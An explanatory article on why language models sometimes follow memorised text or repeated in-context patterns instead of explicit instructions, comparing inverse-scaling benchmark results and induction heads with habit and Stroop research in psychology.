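# When Language Models Follow Learned Patterns Instead of Instructions, and Whether This Is Habit

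## Learned priors, instructions and the test for a habit

Language models sometimes complete a famous line, recite the published solution to a puzzle whose terms have changed, or continue a repeating pattern, despite instructions to do something else. For example, a prompt from Memo Trap, a test set of altered quotations, calls for a quotation that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". Many of the models that McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) tested in *Inverse Scaling* preferred "fonder", the ending of the proverb, to the correct word, "heavy".

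People do similar things. A driver who means to stop for milk may drive straight home out of habit, in the everyday sense of the word. Psychologists define a habit more strictly, as an action that a cue triggers and that continues even when the person no longer wants its outcome, and they have a laboratory test for it. A model that writes "fonder" looks like the driver, but whether it would pass the test depends on what makes the familiar word more likely and on what the test measures.

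### Where the familiar answer comes from

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its weights are the numbers inside the network that determine those probabilities. During pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Writers have followed "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder" many times, and each occurrence pushes the weights in the same direction, until those five words alone make "fonder" almost certain. A learned prior is a preference like this one, which the model has from its training before it takes the prompt's instruction into account.

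A model's weights stay fixed during use, and only the prompt changes. McKenzie and colleagues therefore distinguish two sources of information, the pretraining text that shaped the weights and the current prompt. The prompt can contradict the pretraining text. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, add the third and last factor that determines a reply, a random draw among the options that the weights and prompt leave open.

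A model receives an instruction as more text, which makes some continuations more likely and others less likely. For a model that has only been pretrained, a request for a quotation ending in "heavy" is just text that might come before a proverb on a web page, and on web pages the word after "Absence makes the heart grow" is nearly always "fonder".

Assistants go through a further stage, post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and answer as an assistant would. OpenAI had fine-tuned some of the models in the 2023 tests on model-written samples that human raters had scored highly. Anthropic had trained others by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. Either method can make a model more likely to comply with an instruction. Neither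 aims to delete the proverb, since a user who asks how the saying ends should still get "fonder". Post-training also changes the weights, so a finished assistant's learned prior comes from both pretraining and post-training.

### The margin

Call "heavy" the instructed answer, because the prompt asks for it, and "fonder" the familiar answer, because training made it likely. One number describes how the two stand:

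margin = log P(instructed answer | prompt) − log P(familiar answer | prompt)

Here P(x | prompt) is the probability the model assigns to x as the continuation of the prompt, and log is the natural logarithm. The model prefers the instructed answer when the value is positive and the familiar one when it is negative.

In an invented example, a model given only the opening of the proverb assigns 0.90 to "fonder" and 0.0009 to "heavy". "Fonder" is a thousand times as likely, and the margin is log(0.0009/0.90), about −6.9. When the request is added in front, "fonder" falls to 0.60, "heavy" rises to 0.20, and the margin becomes log(0.20/0.60), about −1.1. The instruction has multiplied the odds of "heavy" against "fonder" by more than 300, but "fonder" is still three times as likely. Software that always takes the most probable token will print "fonder" every time, while software that samples tokens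 in proportion to their probabilities will print "heavy" in about one run out of five. Someone who saw only the printed word "fonder" might wrongly conclude that the instruction had no effect.

An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so longer answers tend to score lower. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, computed the same difference of log probabilities both as a sum and as an average per token. The direction of the effect differed between the two in one of 44 combinations of model and item type. The margin is also limited because it compares only two answers. Both may be improbable, and the model may write something else.

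Wang's experiment also shows that a learned prior can interfere with an answer that comes out correct, so the size of the margin matters as well as its sign. In the prompts, a glossary gives an ordinary word a temporary meaning, such as "forest" for "doctor", and the model must supply a word related to "doctor". "Forest" is the instructed answer and "hospital" the familiar one. For comparison, Wang replaced "doctor" with words that have only weak associations, such as "class", and kept the same two answers. In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, the margin averaged about +16.6 with the neutral words and about +8.0 with "doctor". Both figures are far above zero, so scoring the choice between these two answers as right or wrong would show no difference, even though the old meaning of "doctor" cut the instructed answer's lead by about half on the logarithmic scale. Across 11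 models, the average reduction ranged from 1.3 to 2.7.

### The devaluation experiment

Two kinds of learning could make a hungry rat press a lever for food pellets, and the pressing would look purposeful either way. The rat may have learned that the lever brings pellets, and press because it wants them. Psychologists call this a goal-directed action, one that the animal chooses for its expected outcome and drops when that outcome loses its value. Or the food may have strengthened a direct link between the situation and the press, so that seeing the lever is enough to trigger pressing. This second kind of learning would make the pressing a habit. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes habits as well-practised behaviours that cues evoke automatically and that the animal performs without the goal "in mind". *Expected Value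 of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* argues that it is too simple to treat "habitual" and "automatic" as synonyms. An experimenter can check whether the action depends on the value of its outcome.

A goal-directed rat and a habitual rat behave alike as long as they want the food pellets. Outcome devaluation is a test that distinguishes them by making the pellets unappealing.

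In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also received a second kind of food regardless of what they did, on separate days in one experiment and in strict alternation within each session in the other. The experimental group then acquired an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing, and the control group acquired an aversion to the free food. Researchers usually produce such an aversion by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal ill. When all the rats went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

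The free food makes the result informative. Both groups had learned to dislike something they had been eating, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. General malaise would therefore have slowed both groups alike. Only the experimental rats had a reason to avoid pressing the lever, and only if they had connected pressing it with the food they now disliked.

The lever delivers no food during the test, a condition psychologists call extinction. If a press produced a pellet, the rat would meet the nauseating food directly after pressing. This would punish the press itself, so even a purely habitual rat would press less. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports a rat experiment in which the results differed with and without food. In extinction, rats with an aversion to the food pressed as much as rats without one, although they visited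 the food tray less, which shows that the aversion had taken hold. When the food came back, the saline-treated rats with the aversion pressed less, but rats on the drug eticlopride did not.

After moderate practice, rats work less for a devalued food, but after extensive practice they keep pressing for it, even though by Bouton's account they would refuse the pellet if someone offered it. Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues first demonstrated this effect of overtraining, which means practice that continues long after the animal has learned the action. The usual explanation is that repetition gradually strengthens the link from cue to response until the link controls the behaviour.

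Whether repetition creates a habit can also depend on how predictable the reward is. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can create a habit when the lever is available for long stretches. His laboratory then let rats earn food only during a 30-second tone, and only about half of the tones brought any food. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, these rats still pressed less once the pellet had lost its value, so they had not formed a habit. When the experimenters arranged for at least one pellet in every tone and kept the total number of rewarded presses equal, the rats did form a habit. Bouton proposes that an animal stops attending to what it is doing once the reward becomes fully predictable. However, rats whose cue was a lever sliding into the box formed habits under either arrangement. Even after a habit has formed, an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings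 can restore goal-directed control.

### Overtraining in people

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported the overtraining effect in humans. Participants who had pressed keys for snacks on three days were less sensitive to devaluation than participants with one day of practice. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts to produce habits by overtraining, the last two of which followed Tricomi's procedure closely.

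| Outcome, and how it lost its value | Participants | Training compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock; experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Avoidance responses fell 74% for the devalued shock and 2% for the other; no reliable effect of training |
| Loud noise; experimenters removed one earpiece | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Responses fell 79% for the devalued noise and hardly changed for the other; no reliable effect of training |
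| Coins worth points; a "stock market crash" made some of them costly | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | Equal sensitivity after short and long training |
| M&Ms or Fritos; participants ate one snack until they wanted no more | 64 | One day (about 1,900 presses) or three (about 8,600) | Equal sensitivity |
| M&Ms or popcorn; participants ate their fill of one | 51 | One day (about 2,100 presses) or three (about 11,400) | Equal sensitivity |

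In all five experiments, people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value, and longer training did not reliably weaken that adjustment in any of them. The noise experiment came closest to an effect (p = 0.062), but its most-trained group was, if anything, more flexible than the group with a middle amount of training.

These results do not rule out habits in people. De Wit and colleagues saw some leftover responding for devalued outcomes in every experiment, especially with the snacks, but the amount did not depend on the length of training. They list several possible reasons for this. The training may have been too short, since one diary study found that a new everyday habit took 66 days to form on average. Tricomi's participants worked inside a noisy and perhaps stressful brain scanner. In the two replications, participants were reminded at the start of every day that they did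 not have to keep pressing for a snack they no longer wanted.

Another problem is that the test itself defines habit and goal-directed control by reference to each other. Someone who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit or a poor grasp of which response brings which outcome, and the behaviour is the same in both cases. De Wit and colleagues suspect that the existing tasks mainly measure goal-directed control, so a poor score need not mean strong habits. Schulz and Scheuber build their proposed devaluation experiment for AI agents around this ambiguity.

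Later experiments have had more success with people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a mobile-phone game in which longer training reduced sensitivity to devaluation, though the most engaged players, who got the most practice and the most rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after a single session of about an hour, but the experiment excluded between 30 and 50 per cent of its participants, and nobody has yet checked the task against other habit tasks or habits in daily life. It is also still unsettled how habits and goals interact when people must act quickly. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, using a task that measures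 both at once. A researcher who applies the criterion to language models is therefore using a test that works well in rats but that psychologists still dispute in people.

### Interference in the Stroop task

A second line of human research is closer to the proverb example because it sets a practised response against an explicit instruction. Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, gave people colour words printed in ink of a different colour, such as the word "green" in red. The mismatched ink made little difference when people read the words, but when they had to name the ink colour, the words slowed them down a great deal and led to more mistakes, even though they knew what they had to do.

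Stroop put the difference down to training, since people read words far more often than they name colours. Later work supports him. *The Stroop Effect* describes an experiment in which MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar had people practise calling unfamiliar white shapes by colour names over several days. The more they practised, the more the shapes interfered with naming the colour of the ink. Upside-down words interfered just as much as upright ones, even though people read them more slowly than they name colours, which counts against the rival explanation that reading interferes because it is faster. One influential model explains the results by the relative strength of two pathways, each of which grows stronger with practice. The theory is still contested, although *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect* (MacLeod, 1991) already drew on some 400 studies.

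Stroop interference resembles a habit in that a familiar cue triggers it, practice strengthens it, and it resists an instruction that the person has understood. But this does not prove that it is a habit. People usually name the ink correctly, though more slowly, which shows that the practised response competes with the instructed one but not that it wins. The interference also depends on the task. When George Klein, in 1964, used colour words that did not name any of the ink colours on the card, interference fell by half, which is hard to explain if each printed word simply triggers its own name with a fixed force. The standard task measures how much a practised response disturbs another one. It does not include devaluation, in which an outcome that people had been working for is made worthless, so it cannot show whether the practised response would persist afterwards. Wang, who borrows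 the design for language models, calls the analogy purely methodological.

### Four questions for a model

To say that a language model acted out of habit is to make several claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Does a familiar cue trigger the response?
2. Does the response grow stronger with repetition?
3. Does it occur although the model has registered the instruction?
4. Does it continue when its outcome loses value?

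An experimenter can test for a trigger by changing the cue and keeping the request. If a model writes "fonder" after the proverb but writes "heavy", as instructed, after an invented line with the same structure, the familiar words are responsible. Wang used this kind of control by exchanging "doctor" for "class".

Repetition is harder to carry over to language models. A rat repeats an action that earns food, whereas in pretraining the text recurs and the algorithm adjusts the weights to predict it. The nearest equivalent is therefore how often a phrase occurs in the training data. Wang measured this only indirectly, through the strength of the preference for the familiar word when the prompt contains no new definition. A stronger preference went with more interference in three of the four kinds of redefinition, but there was no clear relation when a word took on the meaning of its opposite.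 Even clear evidence of repetition would do little to show that the behavior is a habit, because Bouton's rats could earn food with more than a thousand lever presses and stay goal-directed.

Saying that a model has registered an instruction means only that the instruction shifted the model's probabilities toward the requested output. This happened in the invented example, where the margin rose from −6.9 to −1.1. But the word "heavy" might become somewhat more probable just because it appears in the prompt, so a fair comparison needs another prompt that contains the word without requesting it. Experiments on people need a similar check, because participants who misunderstood would look exactly like participants with a habit. After the shock experiment, de Wit and colleagues asked participants how sure they were that the disconnected side was now safe, and the two groups averaged 86 and 83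 out of 100.

AI research also uses "goal-directed" in a different sense, which can be confused with the one used here. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They score it by comparing a model's performance with what its separately measured abilities would allow. Most models of early 2025 fell short on simple block-building tasks, often because they measured the blocks too few times. A low score shows unused ability, but the test doesn't measure the effects of cues or devalued outcomes. Everitt and colleagues also point out that when a model measures the same block repeatedly, the count alone doesn't show whether the model is being deliberately careful or is stuck in a loop.

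A response is a habit if it persists after its outcome has lost its value. The proverb prompt cannot test for this, because "fonder" never produced a reward in that conversation that could be devalued. The prompt only instructs the model to use a different word. Devaluation has to target the outcome, as in De Wit's coin experiment, where the screen crossed out coins rather than keys and participants had to work out for themselves which key presses had become pointless. If they had been told not to press the left key, they would not have had to work this out, and the experiment would have tested obedience instead.

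Ignoring an instruction and being insensitive to an outcome can each occur without the other. An office agent might be told to order toner every Monday and keep ordering it after the company has got rid of the printer. The agent follows its instruction, but the orders no longer serve any purpose. The model that completes the proverb with "fonder" disobeys a clear request, but the proverb doesn't show whether the model would stop an action once the outcome was no longer worth having.

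## Memorized text against an explicit instruction

The proverb prompt was an entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that ran from June to October 2022. Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones, but the organisers offered money for tasks on which they do worse. Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" when performance on a task falls as training computation increases. In several of the winning tasks, a plain request in the prompt conflicted with something models had learned in training.

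### How the contest worked

McKenzie and colleagues, who ran the contest, asked entrants for at least 300 test items with correct answers, an argument that failure on the task would matter, and a plot of the scores of GPT-3 models of different sizes. They received 99 submissions over two rounds and gave 11 of them third prizes of $5,000 each. They did not award the $100,000 grand prize or any of the five $20,000 second prizes, largely because no entry showed convincingly that the failure would have serious consequences in real use.

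Entrants could query GPT-3 themselves, so they might have picked items that exploited its quirks. To guard against this, the organisers also ran the submissions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Across all the models, training took from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic), so the largest took about a hundred thousand times as much computation as the smallest. In these results, a "larger" model is one whose training took more computation, either because it has more weights or because it saw more text.

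Wrong answer labels would also produce inverse scaling, since a better model would disagree with them more often. To check for this, workers from the data-labelling company Surge AI answered a random sample of at least 50 items from each winning task. They agreed with every sampled label on the three tasks described below, so the prompts were clear to them.

Each item in these three tasks came with two possible answers. The organisers computed the probability that a model assigned to each answer, rather than having it write one, and rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1. Accuracy is the percentage of items on which the correct answer had the larger share, meaning a margin above zero. Guessing would score 50%.

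A second score, the classification loss, also takes account of the size of the margin:

share of the instructed answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

loss = −log(share) = log(1 + e^(−margin)), averaged over all items

In the invented example from the previous section, the margin between "heavy" and "fonder" was −6.9 without the request and −1.1 with it. Both results count as wrong when measuring accuracy, but the loss falls from 6.9 to 1.4. A model that gives the two answers equal probability has a loss of 0.69. When a model gets every item wrong, its accuracy stays at zero, and only the loss can show whether it is getting better or worse.

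### Copying a sentence with its error

Resisting Correction, by Joe Cavanagh, Andrew Gritsevskiy and Derik Kauffman, has 7,344 items. A typical prompt contains an instruction to repeat the input, then two ordinary sentences, each followed by an exact copy. The third sentence has a misspelling: "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." Its copy stops just before the misspelled word, and the model must choose between "prios" and "priors". Other items change one word of a famous quotation or turn a singular into a plural.

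Small models usually reproduced the error, while larger ones corrected it more often. Accuracy showed signs of recovery at the largest sizes of Meta's OPT, Google's PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models, but Chinchilla was the only series in which the largest model beat the smallest.

The decline was stronger in Anthropic's models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback and in FeedME, OpenAI's fine-tuned versions of GPT-3. McKenzie and colleagues found this surprising, because the tuning was meant to make models better at following instructions. They did not test the reason. Perhaps raters prefer correctly spelled text, in which case tuning on their ratings would also favour "priors". The input format may also have affected the Anthropic scores, because those models were meant to receive dialogue and the organisers gave them plain text.

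### Ending a proverb differently

Memo Trap, by Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu, contains 936 items like the one about absence and the heart. In one part of the set, the prompt calls for a positive statement, but the memorized text is hateful, such as a racist law from the Jim Crow era.

In most series, accuracy fell with each increase in model size. OPT and PaLM showed small rises at the largest sizes, but both started above 50% and finished below it. The companies trained their models on different text and still got very similar curves, which suggests that the effect does not come from one unusual training set.

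OpenAI also shared results for GPT-4 and an early fine-tuned version of it on five of the winning tasks. Both scored below 50% on Memo Trap, and GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model. The GPT-4 models improved on earlier ones in three of the other four tasks, so the weakness was not general. OpenAI did not disclose how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so its score can't be placed exactly on the curve.

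### Treating pi as 462

Xudong Shen's task, Redefine, has 1,244 items. One prompt redefines π as 462, and the model has to give the first digit of π. The answer is 4 under the new definition and 3 under the usual one. For the second round, Shen added ordinary words redefined to mean their opposites.

The curves were noisier than those for Memo Trap, but in every series the largest model did worse than the smallest. All the series started above 50%, and more than half ended at or below it.

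McKenzie and colleagues published most of their results as graphs. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, give exact figures for PaLM, which they tested with the same prompts and scoring. The columns show each model's size in billions of weights.

| Accuracy of PaLM (guessing = 50%) | 1 | 8 | 62 | 540 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
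| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |

Models give the familiar answer much more often on some tasks than on others. Even the worst PaLM model copied the error correctly in almost three quarters of the Resisting Correction items, whereas no PaLM model above the smallest size chose the requested ending in much more than 40% of the Memo Trap items. The examples in the Resisting Correction prompts may account for some of this gap, since they show the model exactly how to copy. The smallest PaLM model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion, so the first drop in each row reflects much more training as well as more parameters. On two of the tasks, accuracy rises again at the largest size, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling.

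### Why larger models did worse

McKenzie and colleagues attribute all three results to a "strong prior", meaning that larger models draw more heavily on what they learned in pretraining and so rely less on the prompt. The memorization research they cite gives this some support. Carlini and colleagues found that models memorized about 19% more of their training text with each tenfold increase in size. Other work found that models memorize repeated passages at a much higher rate than passages that occur only once. Proverbs and the value of π appear often in large collections of text.

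The first half of the explanation fits the data better than the second. The margin has two parts:

margin with the instruction = margin without it + shift caused by the instruction

In the invented example, the instruction shifted the margin by +5.8, which was not enough to bring it above zero. A smaller model that has memorized the proverb less strongly might start with a margin of −3 and shift by +4, ending at +1 and getting the item right. The instruction shifted the larger model's margin more, but that model still got the item wrong because its margin started further below zero. Lower accuracy in larger models could therefore occur whether they rely on the prompt less, just as much, or more.

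Memo Trap seems to have been designed with a similar idea in mind. *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, the organisers' announcement of the results, states that memorization overrides the ability of larger models "to otherwise better follow instructions". Testing this requires a second prompt without the instruction. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) includes such a pair for Memo Trap, in which one prompt asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and the other just asks for a quote. The contest scored only the first kind, so its results show the combined effect of memorization and the instruction, not the effect of each.

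Wei and colleagues suggest instead that each task contains an easier "distractor task", which in Memo Trap is reciting the quotation. Small models can do neither task and score about 50%. Medium-sized models can recite the quotation but cannot override the recitation, so they do worse than chance. The largest models can do the real task. PaLM's Memo Trap scores start at 54.6%, as this account predicts, but its scores on the other two tasks start at 92.6% and 71.5%, far too high for guessing. On Resisting Correction, the small models may have done well because copying is easy for a model that has no strong bias toward standard spelling.

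The two explanations overlap, and the organisers did not separate them consistently. Their announcement gives Redefine as an example of a hard task with an easier one inside it, while the later paper lists it under strong priors. Wei and colleagues call their own account speculative.

### Swapped names in Python

In Python, the function `len` returns the length of an object, and `print` displays a value. Programmers can reassign these names. After the line `len, print = print, len`, `len` displays values and `print` returns lengths. To display the length of x, code must then use `len(print(x))` instead of the usual `print(len(x))`. The swap creates a test much like Redefine, except that Python's rules determine which answer is correct.

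Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built 1,000 such items from real code. They downloaded 559 public software projects and randomly selected functions that had a written description and used at least two of Python's built-in functions. For each function, they wrote a prompt consisting of a line that swapped two of these built-ins, the function's opening line and its description. The swap made the original code wrong, and the correct answer was the same code with the two names exchanged. As in the contest, they compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two versions.

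Every model tested, from OpenAI, Meta, Salesforce and Google, preferred the wrong version of the code on every item. Accuracy was therefore zero at all sizes, and only the loss could show an effect of size. The table gives the correlation between model size and loss, both on logarithmic scales. A value near 1 means larger models preferred the wrong version more strongly.

| Model family | Correlation of size with loss |
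|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.97 |
| OPT | 0.94 |
| InstructGPT | 0.94 |
| CodeGen, several programming languages | 0.46 |
| CodeGen, further training on Python | 0.10 |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.01 |
| Codex | −1.00 |

Only the first three families, which trained mainly on ordinary text, show clear inverse scaling. The figure for Codex, OpenAI's code model, means little because it is based on two models, and any two points lie on a straight line. Most of the other families have only four to six sizes, which Miceli-Barone and colleagues list as a limitation of the study.

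The length of the answers may have contributed to the score of zero on 1,000 items, which looks more extreme than any result in the contest. If a function uses the swapped names several times, the model has to make an unlikely choice each time, so the occasional item on which it favors the correct name at only one point will still be wrong.

Two other results are consistent with repetition strengthening the preference for the usual names. Salesforce made the Python versions of CodeGen by training the multi-language versions further on Python, and the Python versions did worse on the swapped names than the models they started from. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also repeated the experiment on GPT-3 with functions that are not built into Python and whose use is less standardized. The models still preferred the usual names, and larger models did so more strongly, but the losses were smaller overall.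 This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not measure how often each name occurs in the training data.

The swap also differs from an ordinary instruction because the prompt never tells the model to use the new names. A model could fail because it has not worked out what the first line implies. In one conversation, the researchers asked ChatGPT to complete the function that prints a length, and it wrote `print(len(x))`. When they asked about the first line, it explained correctly that the two names had traded places. It then defended its original answer through several rounds of hints, including a request to think step by step, even though its own correct explanation was already in the conversation. This is one conversation with one model, but it comes closer than the contest to showing that a familiar response can persist after a model has registered what the prompt says.

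GPT-4 explained the swap correctly but made the same mistake at first. Asked whether its code was right, it withdrew the answer and wrote `len(x)`, which displays x instead of its length. After one more question, it wrote `len(print(x))`. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the models could not produce the correct code even with hints, but GPT-4's final version, which they quote in full, is correct.

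### Longer endings, written answers and untrained models

McKenzie and colleagues note that a model may give "fonder" a high probability in Memo Trap because the word could begin a longer ending that does what the prompt asks, such as "fonder and the suitcase heavy". They suggest adding a full stop to each option, but the examples in their paper and in the announcement already have them. The problem matters little for items in this form, because a model that predicts a longer ending will give "fonder" followed by a full stop a low probability. It also doesn't affect Resisting Correction, since nothing that comes later can undo a mistake in a copy, or the question about the first digit of π.

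The fixed options are a more serious limitation. PaLM's largest model chose the requested ending in 40% of the Memo Trap items, but it might not recite the proverb in the other 60% if it could write freely, since it could write neither ending. Later researchers have scored what models write. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) counts an answer to a Memo Trap prompt only if it exactly matches the expected one. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) gives the model the prompt as a user's message and has it generate a reply token by token. Scoring written answers brings the first problem back, though, because requiring an exact match could reject a longer line that ends in the right word.

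In some tests from the time, models also gave the familiar answer when they had to write a reply, not only when researchers compared the probabilities of fixed options. McKenzie and colleagues reproduce a reply in which GPT-4 corrects a spelling error that it should have copied. Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models two solved examples with swapped names and asked it to write a third, and it used the usual names every time they ran the test. They also tested four chat models whose providers did not reveal probabilities. They showed each model both versions of a program in one message and asked for the number of the one more likely to be correct. Each pair appeared in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. Anthropic's two Claude models were right in 10 to 18% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in fewer than 4%, while guessing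 would have given 50%. It remains unknown how often models would have given the familiar answer in free writing on the contest tasks.

Tuned models had the same trouble as models that had only been pretrained. This addresses the last objection, that most models in the contest were of the second kind, and it makes little sense to accuse those of ignoring an instruction. On Memo Trap, the only exceptions to the steady decline were OPT and PaLM, neither of which had any instruction training. On Redefine, the largest model did worse than the smallest in the tuned series too. The fine-tuned version of GPT-4 scored below 50% on Memo Trap, and the chat models in the Python study had all been trained extensively as assistants.

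There is less evidence that tuning makes the problem worse. It comes mainly from the FeedME models, which declined more than most on Resisting Correction. The same four models, called InstructGPT in the Python study, did worse there than the GPT-3 models they came from. Yet on Pattern Match Suppression, in which the model must break a repeating pattern, FeedME models were among the few larger models to get any items right.

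All of these scores are for models from 2023 or earlier, and later models behave differently. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on the same three tasks. Accuracy mostly held steady or rose with longer reasoning, although Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap with extended reasoning than without it.

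## Patterns repeated within the conversation

The models in the contest had learned "fonder" and the usual value of π in training. The current conversation can also make a response likely. After "fig, lamp, fig, lamp, fig," a model will predict "lamp", although hardly any training text pairs those words. A regularity set up within the conversation is an in-context pattern. Like a learned prior, it can compete with an instruction. The margin measures this competition in the same way, with the next item of the pattern in place of the familiar answer.

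### How a model continues a repetition

A language model passes text through a stack of layers containing attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers work together to continue a repetition, such as A B A B A.

1. The first head copies into every token a record of the token before it. Both Bs now carry the information that an A came before them.
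2. The second head, called an induction head, starts from the last A. It searches for earlier tokens whose record shows an A, and finds the Bs.
3. It copies B forward, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

One layer would not be enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, B and a later A share no information at the start. The first head has to copy information about A into B's position before the second head can find B. *Talking Heads* (2024) uses the same five letters as an example, in which the last A attends to the last B. If the commas are included, the final token is a comma, and commas come before both letters, so the second head has to match the A before the comma as well. The definition Olsson and colleagues use allows for this, because an induction head may match recent tokens as well as the current one.

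Researchers identify induction heads by showing a model a random string of tokens twice. A head qualifies if, during the second pass, it attends to the token that came next the first time and makes that token more likely. Because the string is random, the model can't predict it from memorized text or familiar sequences such as the alphabet. Induction heads work "over the context, rather than over the training data". They form during training, but they learn only the general rule of continuing a repetition and take the items to repeat from the conversation.

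When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small models, the models became much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Induction heads are therefore a plausible explanation for how large assistants handle repeated text, but testing only the assistants' answers cannot confirm this.

### Ending a sequence unexpectedly

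Pattern Match Suppression, Tomasz Korbak's entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, uses 1,428 items to test whether a model will follow an instruction to break a repeated pattern. One prompt asks for six symbols that alternate between A and B "but ending unexpectedly" and supplies the first five, "A, B, A, B, A,". The model must choose between A and B for the sixth, and the correct answer is A because B would continue the pattern.

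Nearly all models from 2022 and 2023 scored close to zero, although guessing would score 50%. Among the larger models, only the two versions of GPT-4 and the FeedME models got any items right. The smallest model in every series except GPT-3 also got some right, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that small models were worse at picking up the alternation. PaLM never scored below 31% on Memo Trap, so a few alternating symbols overrode an instruction more reliably than a famous proverb did.

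McKenzie and colleagues class this as a distractor task, because continuing the pattern is an easy task that distracts from the real one, interrupting it. They class Memo Trap separately, as a strong prior task, because memorized text conflicted with the prompt. Here the prompt contains both the instruction and the pattern. The distinction is not sharp, since they also describe this failure in terms of models' "priors about frequent pattern completions". Induction heads show why both descriptions fit, since models learn to continue repetitions during training but get the repeated symbols from the prompt.

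The word "unexpected" is also underspecified, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. A sequence ending in C would surprise a reader too, and the same prompt specifies alternating symbols, which makes B the natural sixth symbol. This matters less than it might seem to, because A and B were the only choices and the human workers agreed with every label they checked. Still, a model could fail this task by misreading the request.

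### Up to fifty scripted answers

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) uses instructions that are much harder to misread. In the simplest version, a user tells the model to answer every question in the conversation with "USA" and then asks questions such as who wrote *Anna Karenina*. The researchers write "EU" as the reply to each of the first 1 to 50 questions, and the transcript presents these replies as the model's own. The model then answers a new question freely, and it has followed the instruction if it writes "USA".

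The main experiment used 13 instructions. Five asked for a fixed answer, such as "USA" or "The earth is round". The other eight asked for a full response, such as translating each question into Russian when the scripted replies were in French, or writing JavaScript code when they were in Python. Camassa and Shiller ran 420 trials per model and instruction, using 35 sets of questions at each of 12 conversation lengths. The table gives the share of trials in which each model followed the instruction, averaged over all lengths, and the number of scripted replies at which the share first fell to half or less.

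| Model | Fixed answers: followed | Half or less after | Full responses: followed | Half or less after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
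| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

Half of the twelve lengths are eight replies or fewer, so the averages overstate the performance of any model that fails only in long conversations. The figure for GPT-5.2 on fixed answers is also uncertain, since another table by Camassa and Shiller puts it at 17%. All these runs were done without reasoning, and reasoning helped considerably in the two models they tested both ways.

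Each additional scripted reply strengthens the pattern but also puts the instruction further back. Tests on long conversations with no competing pattern would separate the two effects, but Camassa and Shiller did not report any. Distance cannot explain everything, because with fixed answers, four models followed the instruction half the time or less after a single scripted reply, when the instruction was only a few lines back.

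General ability did not reliably predict which models would resist the repeated pattern. For fixed answers, resistance did not correlate significantly with scores on either a test of scientific knowledge or a test of instruction-following. For full responses, the correlation with the instruction-following test was 0.55, just short of significance.

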